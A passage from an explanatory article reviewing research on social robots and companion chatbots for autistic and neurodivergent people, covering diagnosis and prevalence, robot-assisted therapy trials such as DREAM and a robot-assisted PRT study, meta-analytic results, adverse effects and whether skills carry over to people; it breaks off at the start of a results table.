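# Effects of social robots, virtual agents and companion chatbots on autistic and neurodivergent users

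## Autism and the kinds of social AI

Social AI means any robot, virtual character or chatbot that a person interacts with as a conversational or social partner. Researchers have tried it with autistic people for more than twenty years, at first mostly using small robots in therapy rooms. Many autistic people now also talk to general chatbots and companion apps at home, with no clinician involved. Developers, clinicians and autistic users disagree about how much social AI helps. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some arises because they are considering different systems or measuring different results.

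### Who the users are

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour and developmental history, usually using the criteria in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, a child must have what the manual calls persistent "deficits" in all three areas of social communication: back-and-forth exchange, nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and making and keeping relationships. The child must also show at least two of four kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and over- or under-reaction to sensory input. The clinician grades social communication and restricted or repetitive behaviour separately, from level 1 ("requires support") to level 3 ("very substantial support"), and notes any language or intellectual impairment.

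The autism diagnosis covers very different people. WHO's *Autism* (2025) describes a range of intellectual functioning from profound impairment to superior levels, and notes that some autistic people live independently while others need care all their lives.

The latest official US estimate is that one in 31 eight-year-olds is autistic. It comes from *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which used 2022 health and school records from 16 sites. Rates differed widely between sites, with 9.7 per 1,000 children in Laredo, Texas, and 53.1 at the Californian site. The WHO's worldwide estimate for 2021 is much lower, at about one person in 127. Such gaps probably depend a lot on how thoroughly people looked for autism. Psychiatric News' *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic* (2026) reports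 on research that found a stable incidence of autism across 12 consecutive birth cohorts, although published prevalence had risen from 0.07% in 1970 to more than 3%.

Autism prevalence is harder to estimate in adults than in children. The team behind England's national psychiatric survey published an estimate for adults in November 2025 and withdrew it in May 2026. Toomse-Smith, Morris and colleagues explain in *Autism spectrum disorder* that they found an analysis error, and then so much unexplained variation between interviewers that they could not replace the estimate. In the survey's 2007 and 2014 rounds, the estimated rate was about one adult in a hundred.

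Shaw and colleagues had cognitive information for 61% of the autistic American eight-year-olds they studied, and classed 39.6% of that group as having an intellectual disability. Profound autism is a narrower category, covering children whose everyday functioning is far below their age and who either have an IQ under 50 or speak little or not at all. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) gives the CDC's new estimate as nearly 17% of autistic eight-year-olds, down from 27% under a looser definition. Many of these children could not hold a typed conversation with a chatbot, so researchers will learn almost nothing about them from a survey of autistic chatbot users.

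Autistic people often have other diagnoses too. *Initial diagnosis patterns of coexisting mental health and neurodevelopmental conditions* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2025) used a national Canadian survey that included 776 autistic people aged 5 to 17. Caregivers reported that 40.6% also had a diagnosis of ADHD and 21.8% an anxiety disorder, with anxiety almost twice as common in girls (35.0%) as in boys (18.8%). Estimates for anxiety vary widely. *Adverse outcomes for autistic people*, a review of reviews, cites 39.6% for children and adolescents, while *Longitudinal Analyses of Mental Health in Autistic Individuals* cites 7.8% for children, 21.5% for adolescents and 27% for adults. Anxiety is hard to distinguish from autism because some symptoms, such as trouble in conversation, can come from either, and few anxiety questionnaires have been validated with autistic people. This also makes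 it hard to tell why an autistic person prefers a chatbot to a colleague. Anxiety may contribute as much as autism, and an anxious user who isn't autistic might behave the same way.

"Neurodivergent" is a broader term than "autistic". It describes people whose minds develop or work differently from the majority's, as in autism or ADHD. *Not on the same wavelength?*, a brain-imaging study of cooperation, describes the related idea of neurodiversity as the endless variation in neurocognitive function within the human species. Almost all the research on social AI concerns autism, so its findings may not hold for someone with ADHD alone.

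### Who controls the conversation

The systems differ in many ways, but the most useful way to sort them is by who decides what the machine does next.

In robot-assisted therapy, a robot delivers part of the exercises while a therapist or other adult is present or supervises. The best-known robot is NAO, a plastic humanoid 57 centimetres tall. *Social Humanoid Robots for Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Puglisi, Caprì and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of running it. The robot can detect the child's behaviour and respond by itself, it can share control with an adult, or a therapist or researcher can operate it remotely without the child noticing. The last arrangement, known as "Wizard of Oz", is the most common for both NAO and other robots. So when a child seems to be getting on with a robot, a hidden adult is often choosing its replies.

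The manufacturer's software chooses what a home robot says, and any supervision comes from the family rather than a therapist. The company Embodied designed Moxie, a toddler-sized robot with huge green eyes, to teach social skills to autistic children. Embodied's founder, Paolo Pirjanian, acknowledged in Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* that children easily come to "think of it as a real being". The company was trying to make Moxie just lifelike enough to hold a child's interest.

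A scripted AI coach is a virtual agent that offers only set exercises and feedback, with no free conversation, so whoever wrote the exercises controls what it does. The distinction between scripted and free conversation can be unclear, since a language model may generate the practice material. Lynn Koegel, a clinical professor at Stanford, and the computer scientist Monica Lam have had autistic adolescents and adults practise skills such as empathetic responses with a text-generating model. Koegel wants an expert in the room, and told Scientific American that her team was not trying to make the AI "a friend or a companion".

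With open-ended chatbots, the user chooses the subject and when to stop, and a model generates every reply. Some, such as ChatGPT, are general assistants, while others, such as Replika and Paradot, offer avatars with adjustable personalities. Any of them becomes a companion chatbot when someone uses it for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not the company marketed it for that purpose.

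A finding about one kind of social AI may well not hold for another. When a robot does well in a therapy room, an adult is there to notice distress, the sessions have a fixed length, and someone has checked the robot's small repertoire beforehand. A companion app used at two in the morning has none of these safeguards, and it may also have features the robot lacked, such as a memory of last week's conversation and a tendency to agree with the user. Likewise, harm from using a companion app all night is poor evidence against twenty supervised minutes with the robot NAO. The users also differ, since the robot studies that Puglisi and colleagues review are about children, while the typical user of a text-based companion reads and writes fluently.

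### Why researchers expected robots to suit autistic people

People in conversation give many signals at once through face, voice, posture and timing, and rarely in the same way twice. A robot can reduce both the number of signals and their variation. KASPAR, a child-sized robot from the University of Hertfordshire, has a silicone face that can do little more than smile, frown, blink, and open and close its mouth. Puglisi and colleagues argue that this makes it more predictable, less distracting and less ambiguous than a human being. These qualities fit the diagnostic criteria for autism, which include insistence on sameness and strong reactions to sensory input. A robot can also repeat an exercise many times in exactly the same tone.

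The other argument for social AI is that users can make mistakes without embarrassment or the loss of a friendship. Elías López, an autistic data analyst in his thirties who uses Paradot, described the app to Scientific American as "a training ground where I can feel safe". He uses it to try out ways of talking about his autism before he tries them with people.

The argument is sensible, but the features that make a robot easy to be with also make it unlike the people it is supposed to prepare someone for. Puglisi and colleagues praise KASPAR for its simplicity, but they also praise another robot, QTrobot, because its more human features should help skills transfer to human company. Robots may also be hard on the senses. The same review warns that NAO's coloured LED eyes, meant to draw a child's attention, could overstimulate some children.

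Much of the predictability argument also doesn't apply to open-ended chatbots, which can answer the same question differently on different days. They still make few social demands, though these may be too few. López complains of his avatars, "They say 'yes' to everything." He finds some protection in the predictability that remains, because an avatar's formulaic replies break the illusion when it flirts with him.

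### Misunderstanding in both directions

The case for robots usually rests on the assumption that autistic people lack a skill and will gain it through practice. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, disputed this in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), a short essay whose ideas many autistic people and a growing number of researchers have adopted. He described a "double empathy problem", which he defined as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, both contribute to it. Non-autistic people notice the problem less often because most people they meet are like themselves. Milton granted that autistic people often lack insight into non-autistic culture, but thought the reverse equally true. He suspected that many autistic people understood non-autistic people better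 than non-autistic people understood them, because they had needed to.

If the idea is right, communication should go well between two autistic people and badly in mixed pairs. An early test with 72 people seemed to support this. The researchers used a diffusion chain, in which one person hears a story and retells it to the next, and so on. Chains of autistic people kept as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more.

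Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) then repeated the experiment in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, with 311 people in Dallas, Edinburgh and Nottingham and predictions registered in advance. The mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favoured a model with no difference between types of chain by a factor of 125 for a factual passage and about 8 for a fictional story. Autistic chains lost detail from the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, but this difference was unpredicted and only just statistically significant. Rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains, and it improved when people knew one another's diagnosis. Crompton and colleagues suggest that a more varied sample and changes of method may explain why their result differs from the earlier one.

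This result weakens the claim that mixed pairs lose information, but it doesn't support the older view that autistic people are markedly worse at passing information on. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, which used a mainly visual and spatial task instead of a story, also found that autistic and non-autistic chains transmitted equal amounts of information.

The evidence on enjoying each other's company supports Milton's view somewhat more than the evidence on getting a story across. Foster, Ackerman and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults*, put 143 adults into groups of four to build a tower for five minutes. All-autistic groups rated the experience as friendlier and more enjoyable than mixed groups did, and the drop in rapport in mixed company was among the autistic members. The signals of rapport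 may also differ between autistic and non-autistic people. According to the review *Communication in Autistic Adults*, mutual gaze and small listening signals such as nods go with higher rapport between non-autistic people, whereas less of both predicts higher rapport between autistic people.

If researchers record an improvement after a robot teaches a child to make more eye contact, the child has, in Milton's terms, learned a custom of the majority. That may be worth having, and some autistic adults seek out this sort of practice. But it addresses only one side of a mutual misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people, and whether it counts as a benefit depends partly on whether the person wanted it.

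### Four results that are easy to confuse

Engagement is how much, how long and how willingly a person interacts with the system. A boy who asks when the robot is coming back is engaged. Performance with the system is how well he does the exercise while using it, such as naming the emotion on QTrobot's screen correctly eight times out of ten. Generalization is the use of a learned skill with other people, in other places or at later times than in training. Reading his sister's face at breakfast would be an example, and neither engagement nor performance with the system measures whether he can do it. López reports something like this when he says that rehearsing with his avatars made him more confident with colleagues, though this is one man's self-report.

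Reliance becomes over-reliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces a person's autonomy or human contact. Someone who wants to cut down on a companion app but can't, and who has stopped answering friends, is over-reliant, though long hours of use are not enough by themselves. One warning sign is substitution, in which a person gives time or social effort to the system instead of to people. Catherine Lord, a clinical psychologist who specializes in autism, told Scientific American that she worries that companion apps may deepen isolation when people use them without a trained therapist's guidance.

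High engagement can be a good or bad sign. A child's wish for more time with the robot looks like success in a therapy trial, but the same wish with a companion app could be the start of over-reliance. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from usage time alone.

### Reading a trial

Children change over six months even without an intervention, so a trial needs a comparison group. Randomization assigns children to groups by chance, which keeps the keenest families or the most talkative children from ending up mostly in one group. It works less well in small trials, because in a trial of fourteen children, such as one early NAO study, two unusual children can shift a group's average.

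The choice of comparison group matters just as much. A waitlist control receives nothing until later, so any advantage over it could come from the robot, the exercises, or a weekly hour with a kind adult. An active control receives another treatment. One NAO trial that Puglisi and colleagues describe assigned 73 children to a behavioural therapy, the same therapy with the robot, or standard care. Comparing the first two groups isolates what the robot added, while comparing robot-assisted therapy with standard care combines the effects of the robot and the therapy.

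Researchers often report the result as an effect size, $d$, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{robot}} - M_{\text{control}}}{SD}$$

If scores on a social skills questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points and the robot group ends up 5 points ahead of the control group, the effect size $d$ is 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the average child in the robot group would score higher than about 69% of the control group. But with 25 children in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to a little over 1, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large as the estimate.

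## Therapy with a social robot compared with therapy without one

Two of the largest trials comparing a robot with a human therapist were part of DREAM, a project the European Commission funded from 2014 to 2019. Engineers in several countries built the system, and psychologists at Babeş-Bolyai University in Romania ran the therapy. They used applied behaviour analysis (ABA), in which a therapist breaks a skill into small steps, gives an instruction for each, and rewards the child for the expected response. In the first trial, both groups of children did the same exercises, one group with a NAO robot across the table and the other with a person.

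### A session in the DREAM project

*The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) describes the therapy room. The child sits at a table facing the robot, or a person in the same role, and a therapist sits at the side. For some exercises, a large touchscreen lies between the child and their partner. The table has three ordinary video cameras and two Kinect depth cameras. The child wears no sensors, because autistic children are often sensitive to unfamiliar clothing and equipment. Software uses the images and sound to estimate where the child is looking, how their head and upper body are moving, which toys are on the table and where a noise came from.

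*Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system turns these estimates into a response. A classifier trained on sessions that therapists had labelled gives the probability that the child is making a particular movement, such as waving or covering his eyes. A second program uses the history of the session to estimate how engaged he is and how well he is doing the task. The controller then takes the robot's next action from a script that therapists wrote. If the child has lost interest, it pauses the script, tries to get his attention back, and then resumes. A separate layer makes the robot blink, shift slightly and turn towards noises so that it seems alive between exercises.

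In real sessions the system recognized the child's facial expression correctly about 64% of the time, and Billing and colleagues left expressions out of their public dataset because the readings were too unreliable. Since the sensing makes many mistakes, a second therapist sits behind the child and watches the system's interpretation on a screen. This supervisor can reject the action the system proposes and pick another before the robot moves. Cao and colleagues call the arrangement "supervised autonomy". It falls between Wizard of Oz control, in which a hidden person chooses everything the robot does, and a fully independent robot, which they considered unfeasible for now and unacceptable to the public where children are involved. They had also developed a way for the robot to learn from the supervisor's corrections, but the robot in the clinic trial did not learn, so its behaviour stayed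 the same throughout.

One reason for giving the robot more autonomy was to save therapists work, but this version did not reduce the number of adults needed per session. A session without the robot needed the partner across the table and the therapist at the side, while a session with the robot needed the therapist and the supervisor.

In every exercise, the robot gives an instruction, waits, and then either praises the child or tells him to try again. If he fails three times, the therapist helps him. The twelve scripts vary in difficulty, and a child who has mastered one level moves to the next.

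In the imitation exercises, the robot performs an action and asks the child to copy it. The first level uses actions with objects, such as playing with a toy car in the usual way. The second uses familiar gestures, such as waving goodbye. The third uses meaningless gestures, so the child can't succeed just by knowing the routine.

Joint attention means attending to the same thing as another person. The touchscreen shows pictures of objects. At the first level, the robot looks at one, points to it and says "look". At the second level it only looks and points, and at the third it only looks, so the child has to follow its gaze.

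The turn-taking exercises are three games on the touchscreen: picking a favourite from five pictures, sorting objects into categories, and continuing a pattern. The child and the robot take turns, and the child earns praise for not touching the screen during the robot's turn. This is only a narrow part of turn-taking, and a child could master it and still interrupt people in conversation.

### The two DREAM trials

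The clinic trial ran at three places in Romania from March 2017 to August 2018. The researchers randomized 70 children aged three to six. Nine did not continue after the first assessment, some because their skills were already too good, which left 30 children with the robot and 31 with a person. Only 41 of these 61 completed every session and the final assessment. The researchers measured change with ADOS, a standard observation in which a trained examiner scores a child's autistic behaviour, and with tests of the three skills, given without praise or hints.

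*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports the outcome for 69 children with a mean age of 4.4. It was published more than seven years after the last session. Results with the robot were equivalent to those of conventional treatment, and engagement was significantly higher. David, Baxter and colleagues describe 12 sessions, two a week, whereas Billing and colleagues count eight; the larger figure may include assessments.

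Engagement in this trial meant smiling and making eye contact, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026). Byford, in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism*, adds that the children seemed less likely to lose interest when the robot was there. They were more engaged with the robot but learned about the same amount. This is some evidence, at least over a few weeks of therapy, against the usual argument that children learn more from robots because they pay more attention. Greater enjoyment would still matter for the children's own sake, and families might persist with therapy for longer.

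The second trial tested a simpler setup, meant for schools and homes. Cao and colleagues admitted that very few people would ever be able to use the original equipment because it was so demanding, and they had already made a version in which an adult supervises NAO from a tablet. David and colleagues gave 63 children, with a mean age of 5.9, five sessions of either robot-assisted therapy or standard treatment, and again found equivalent outcomes. The Star reports that children in this trial imitated a robot better than they imitated a human. This result measures performance with the system, and may be weak evidence of how well they would copy another child.

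### Equivalence and the missing untreated group

Researchers often describe two treatments as equivalent when they have only failed to find a difference between them. An ordinary significance test assumes that the difference is zero and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. A small trial will rarely reject it, even if the treatments differ. In 2013 Huskens and colleagues compared three children who practised asking questions with a NAO robot with three who practised with a therapist, and found no significant difference. With only six children, the groups would have had to differ by more than two standard deviations for the difference to be significant.

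An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, $\Delta$, which is the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. They then assume that the true difference between the robot group's mean and the human group's mean is at least that large, and see whether the data can rule it out:

$$H_0: |\mu_{\text{robot}} - \mu_{\text{human}}| \geq \Delta \qquad H_1: |\mu_{\text{robot}} - \mu_{\text{human}}| < \Delta$$

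Researchers calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for "much worse" and one for "much better". A small trial now makes equivalence harder to show, because it gives a wide interval that extends past the margin.

The meaning of "equivalent" depends on the margin. If 69 children are split about evenly and the analysis ignores their starting scores, the 90% interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations either side of the observed difference. To show equivalence with a margin of 0.5, the robot and human groups would have to finish within about 0.1 standard deviations of each other, and with a margin of 0.3 even identical averages wouldn't be enough. Adjusting for starting scores narrows the interval, perhaps by a good deal. The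 trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, specifies an equivalence design but no margin, so a parent can't tell how much worse than a therapist the robot might be even if the trial finds them equivalent.

In 2019, with 27 children recruited to DREAM, Cao and colleagues found that both groups had improved, with no significant difference between them. They concluded that the robot could match human therapy, but the lack of a significant difference does not establish equivalence. The ADOS part of that interim result came from eleven children, six with the therapist and five with the robot. The final trials are much better evidence because they are larger and at least the first had equivalence as its stated aim from the start.

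Even strong evidence that the two treatments are equivalent would not show that either one worked. The Star reports the authors' caution that no group of children went without therapy. Four-year-olds develop quickly, and they do better on a test they have taken before. The two treatments would still come out equivalent if every child would have improved as much without therapy.

Matching the results of standard therapy is weak evidence that robot therapy works in the clinic trial, and weaker evidence in the second. Billing and colleagues describe ABA as the treatment with the most consistent empirical support, but they also say that it has to be intensive and extensive to be effective, and five sessions are neither. Evidence for long courses of ABA can't show that a short one works. A waitlist group would have shown whether the therapy worked, though some children would have had to wait a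 few weeks for it.

Hedrih (2025), in *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children*, describes a trial that compared a robot group with a group that received a comparable intervention from a human therapist and with a control group. The robot group improved more than either of the others in communication and reciprocal interaction. This is a stronger result for robots than anything DREAM found, and the two results are hard to reconcile if a robot is simply another way to deliver the same exercises.

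### Trials with other comparison groups

The Dutch trial of 73 children that Puglisi and colleagues described also found an advantage for the robot. The therapy was Pivotal Response Treatment (PRT), a less structured therapy related to ABA in which the therapist follows the child's interests and mainly teaches parents to use the method at home. *Pivotal Response Treatment with and without robot-assistance for children with autism* (van den Berk-Smeekens, de Korte and colleagues, 2021) compared 25 children who had PRT, 25 who had PRT with a NAO robot, and 23 who had the clinic's usual care, which could include family therapy, social skills groups or medication. PRT took 20 weekly sessions. The robot was used for the first 15 minutes of 14 of them, or three and a half hours in all, and the therapist controlled everything it did.

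When treatment ended at week 20, parents' ratings of social skills did not differ significantly between the robot group, the group given PRT alone and the group given usual care. By week 32 the robot group's ratings were much better, with an effect size of 0.88 against PRT alone and 0.87 against usual care. Half the children in the robot group had improved their score by more than a quarter, compared with 12% after PRT alone and 20% after usual care. ADOS examiners who didn't know which treatment each child had received scored 64% of the robot group in a lower severity category at week 20 than before treatment, compared with 14% for PRT alone and 22% for usual care.

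Other measures gave different results. Teachers saw no difference between the groups. Psychiatrists who rated the children's overall functioning without knowing their treatment also saw none, although the percentages tended to favour the robot group. Children in the two PRT groups spoke up unprompted equally often when the therapist gave them an opening. The two PRT groups taken together did no better than usual care.

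Several things make the large effects less certain. Parents knew whether their child had worked with a robot. One therapist, also a first author of the paper, ran the robot for every child, so its effect can't be separated from that of her skill and enthusiasm. Nine children in the plain PRT group stopped the treatment early, compared with four in the robot group. Another five in the robot group had extra treatment. The robot might have helped keep families in therapy, which would be a real benefit, but any gains from the extra treatment shouldn't be credited to the robot.

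PRT is supposed to work through what parents do at home, but on video, parents in the robot group used the technique correctly only 20% of the time, compared with 36% in the group without a robot. Oddly, the children in the robot group still seem to have improved more. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues call the trial exploratory, and the effect would be surprisingly strong for three and a half hours with a robot. The blinded ADOS result is the best reason to repeat the trial with more therapists.

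An Italian team used a crossover design to test iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. ISRCTN's *Using robots-assisted training to boost social skills in children with autism* describes a plan to teach autistic children theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want or feel. Each child has a period of robot-assisted training and a period of traditional therapy, in random order. *Enhancing theory of mind in autism through humanoid robot interaction* reports that robot-assisted therapy significantly improved social cognition.

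A crossover trial compares each child's results under both treatments, which is useful because autistic children differ so much from one another, but it is poorly suited to teaching because its effects last. When a patient switches drugs, the first drug leaves the body, but a child who has learned in March that his friend can be mistaken about where a toy is still knows it in May. He then starts the second treatment at a higher level, with less left to learn. Using both treatment orders balances this out on average as long as the two treatments have lasting effects of about the same size, which they won't if the robot teaches better or its lessons last longer.

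*A randomized controlled trial of the effects of dog-assisted versus robot dog-assisted…* (Van Der Steen, Kamphorst and Griffioen, 2025) tested whether a real dog helps, and used a robot dog to control for the novelty and attention that any new activity brings. The 65 participants were 7 to 16 years old; 31 were autistic and 34 had Down syndrome. Twenty-four had five weekly sessions with a real dog, 21 had nearly identical sessions with CHiP, a toy robot 30 centimetres long that obeys commands and chases a ball, and 20 had no treatment.

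Parents reported greater improvement in emotion regulation and emotional attunement among the children with the real dog than in either of the other groups. The groups did not differ in social confidence, conversation, social cognition or social motivation. Most of the children with the largest improvements had worked with a dog, and most of those who did worst had worked with the robot.

The groups are hard to compare, though, because the researchers recruited the robot group later and separately instead of assigning those children at random. The paper's first author delivered all the robot sessions at a university, while experienced dog therapists delivered the other sessions near the children's homes. She and her colleagues had predicted that the real dog would help more. The Dutch PRT team, which also had an author run the robot, had predicted that the robot would help more. Both teams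 found what they expected in ratings by parents who knew which treatment their child had received.

The lack of results for KASPAR, a robot with a silicone face, is an important gap in this literature. Mengoni and colleagues published a protocol for a KASPAR trial in 2017, but it was for a feasibility trial, which tests whether families will join, stay and fill in the questionnaires. Such trials are usually too small to show whether the treatment works.

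### Pooled results

Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues (2022), in *The use of social robots with children and young people*, did what they believe was the first meta-analysis of robot interventions for autistic children. They found 40 studies, none of which used KASPAR, with an average of about ten autistic participants each. Seventeen of the studies were randomized, and 12 of those, with 346 participants, gave enough data to combine. In most of the 12, the control group worked with a human therapist, and in three it was on a waitlist. The effect size is Hedges' $g$, which is $d$ corrected for small samples. A positive value favours the robot.

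| Outcome or setting | Trials | $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social skills | 7 | 0.35 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| Emotional skills | 2 | 0.63 | −1.43 to 2.69 |
| Motor skills | 3 | −0.10 | −1.08 to 0.89 |
| All outcomes | 12 | 0.33 | 0.08 to 0.57 |
| All outcomes, in clinics | 5 | 0.57 | 0.16 to 0.98 |
| All outcomes, at home | 2 | 0.16 | −0.56 to 0.89 |
| All outcomes, in schools | 4 | −0.16 | −0.85 to 0.53 |

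On social measures, the average child in a robot group did better than about 64% of the control group. The results of the seven trials were very similar. We can conclude almost nothing from the emotional and motor results, because the intervals include both large benefits and large harms. Effects were bigger in younger children, and age accounted for nearly a third of the variation between trials. The number of hours with the robot made no detectable difference.

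Robots' better results in clinics than in schools may reflect the skills tested and not only the setting, because at least two of the four school trials came from one Hong Kong team and tested gestures. Kouroupa and colleagues attribute the school result to too few trials that varied too much.

Of the 40 studies, seven were rated strong, 16 moderate and 17 weak. The most common problem, found in 38 of the 40 studies, was that the people scoring the children knew who had worked with the robot, usually because they were scoring videos in which it was visible. An observer who hopes that the robot works may count a doubtful glance as eye contact. This bias could produce a good part of an effect of 0.35. Studies without randomization also reported benefits more often than randomized ones (78% against 65%), as one would expect if weaker methods exaggerate the benefits.

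The two DREAM trials came later. Their 132 children would add more than a third to the pooled sample. Because the trials found therapy with a robot equivalent to therapy with a human therapist, including them would probably lower the average effect. A separate meta-analysis with 408 participants found a large positive effect, according to Behaviorist Book Club, a website that offers training credits to behaviour therapists. The website advises its readers to add a 25-minute robot block to their group schedules. The large effect is hard to reconcile with the DREAM results unless many of the comparison groups received little or no treatment.

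More studies alone won't settle how therapy with a social robot compares with therapy without one. *Robots for Autism Therapy*, by Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, counts 304 studies between 2001 and 2024. Much of the early work consisted of short, tightly structured sessions in laboratories or clinics.

### Children and adults the trials left out

The Dutch trial accepted only children who had an IQ of at least 70 and could speak at least single words. Its three groups had average IQs between 100 and 106. Shaw and colleagues classed about 40% of autistic eight-year-olds with cognitive records as having an intellectual disability, so the IQ rule alone excludes a large part of the autistic population. The robot-dog trial accepted children with low IQs, most of whom had Down syndrome, but they all had to be able to follow simple instructions and express themselves in words. DREAM's registration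 required only an autism diagnosis and an ADOS score in the clinical range.

It is often impossible to tell what abilities the participants in this field's studies had. Only 16 of the 40 studies that Kouroupa and colleagues reviewed measured IQ. A few studies, including some in which every child scored below 75, involved children with intellectual disabilities, but several of these were rated weak. Children with higher IQs may have benefited more, but the result was not statistically significant, and IQ figures were missing for four of the 12 pooled trials. Researchers can't yet say whether a robot is likely to help a child who doesn't speak.

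The studies also included few girls, with nine among the 61 children in Billing and colleagues' dataset and 12 among the 73 in the Dutch trial. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues found that 45% of girls and 15% of boys had clearly improved by the end of treatment, according to their parents' ratings, but the 45% amounts to about five girls. The meta-analysis only covered participants up to age 18. A few trials with adults exist, some of them on job interviews.

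The researchers also seldom asked the children what they thought, and only three of the 40 studies used children's own reports. DREAM's designers consulted children, parents and teachers, according to Byford, but the published outcomes are an examiner's scores, the skill tests and how much the child smiled and looked. Cao and colleagues describe a survey of 416 people in which 85% found it acceptable to use robots to help autistic children. Parents of autistic children made up 22% of the respondents, and therapists and teachers 16%. Damian Milton's objection applies equally to therapy with and without a robot, since comparing two ways of teaching a child to follow a gaze can't show whether the child benefits from learning it. van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues suggest letting children choose between the two kinds of therapy and asking them why.

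### Adverse effects

Of the 40 studies in the meta-analysis, four mentioned adverse events, one of which reported none. In another, a child was aggressive towards a sibling during their shared sessions with a NAO robot. In a third, the robot distressed one child too much for the child to finish a 15-minute session. Kouroupa and colleagues concluded that they couldn't assess safety because the other 36 studies had not recorded it. Van den Berk-Smeekens and colleagues don't list adverse events, but they report that some families stopped treatment, mostly because of psychiatric or family problems that needed other care.

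In the fourth study, a trial by Zheng and colleagues, children aged about one and a half to three had four ten-minute sessions of joint attention practice with NAO. Three children left in distress at the first session, one from the robot group and two from the waitlist group. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions*, a review of randomized trials, describes the differences between the remaining children in the two groups as small and non-significant. Results varied widely within the trial, with some children improving markedly and others getting worse. *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* takes this as a strong sign that robots may not suit every young autistic child.

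In an early DREAM pilot with 11 children, Cao and colleagues also noticed that the robot made children more active in general, so both helpful and unhelpful behaviour appeared more often than with a therapist. A trial that counts only smiles and correct answers will miss the unhelpful behaviour. A child who leaves in tears on the first day usually has no final score, so the child's distress doesn't count against the robot unless the researchers report it separately.

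## Whether skills practised with a robot carry over to people

DREAM and the Dutch trial mainly tested whether therapy with a robot did as well as therapy without one. Parents usually also want their child to use the skill with them, with classmates or with a bus driver. Researchers can measure this only by watching the child with people. DREAM did so in part, because human examiners scored the ADOS, but many robot studies count only how the child behaves towards the robot. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) recommends measuring outcomes such as how often a child spontaneously approaches a caregiver or another child.

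### New people, new places and later times

A boy who has learned to follow a robot's gaze in a clinic may also follow his therapist's gaze there, but not follow anyone's gaze in the playground. Three months later, he may no longer follow the robot's or the therapist's gaze even in the clinic. Because a skill can carry over to new people, new settings or later times without carrying over to the others, a trial needs a separate test for each.

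Researchers can test whether gaze-following carries over to new people by having someone who took no part in the training look at an object and seeing whether the child looks too. If the usual therapist does this, a child who looks may only have learned what that therapist wants. To test whether the skill carries over to new settings, researchers repeat the task somewhere the child has never practised, preferably during an ordinary activity. To test whether it lasts, they repeat the task weeks or months after the last session, and they also have to retest a comparison group on the same dates.

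The robot should be out of the room during every test of whether a skill carries over to people. Its presence can become a cue for the practised behaviour, and a child who responds to adults only when he sees the robot has learned a much narrower skill than intended. The tester shouldn't give hints or praise, because these would turn the test into another lesson. Every test also needs a baseline from before the training.

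Some studies of training without robots test whether skills last or carry over to new places and people. In *The Effect of Bug-in-Ear eCoaching on Pre-Service Teachers’ Implementation*, trainee teachers worked on communication with three autistic children. The researchers tested for carry-over in playgrounds and at a teacher's home, and ran follow-up sessions for up to seven weeks. ASAT's *Toward meaningful outcomes* describes conversation training in which participants were tested with several unfamiliar adults or peers. But such tests are often missing outside robot research too. Of the 15 studies covered by *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Management Interventions in Teaching Daily Living Skills*, only five tested generalization and seven tested whether the skill lasted.

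### A month with a robot at home

In *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) reported an early attempt to test children away from a robot after weeks of practice with it. The Yale team put robots in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12. Each child was to use the robot with a caregiver for 30 minutes a day for 30 days, and no researcher operated it.

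The robot was a prototype of Jibo, a tabletop machine about 30 centimetres tall with animated eyes and a head and body that can turn right round. It began each session with a story and then ran three games on a touchscreen. In one game, the child built a rocket on the screen while the caregiver looked away, then had to tell the caregiver how to build the same one, so the child practised with a person as well as with the robot. The software made a game harder when the child got more than 75% of answers right and easier when the child got less than 25% right.

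Between these tasks, the robot used its gaze to direct the child's attention. When the child looked at the robot, the robot turned towards the screen. Once the child looked there, the robot turned towards the caregiver. The designers hoped the child would follow its gaze, so that the robot would repeatedly direct the child's attention to a person.

Children averaged 23 sessions, which were almost as long at the end of the month as at the beginning. Between 58% and 100% of the children reached the top level, depending on the game. These are good results for engagement and performance with the system, but they don't show that the skills carried over to interactions with people.

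On four dates, a researcher tested whether the skills carried over to people by playing with each child without the robot and working six prompts into the play. The prompts tested whether the child followed the researcher's gaze, answered to their own name, returned a greeting or noticed what the researcher was interested in. Two children lacked scores for at least one date and a third child was outside the age range covered by the test's norms, which left nine children.

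| When the child took the test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Difference from the day the robot arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
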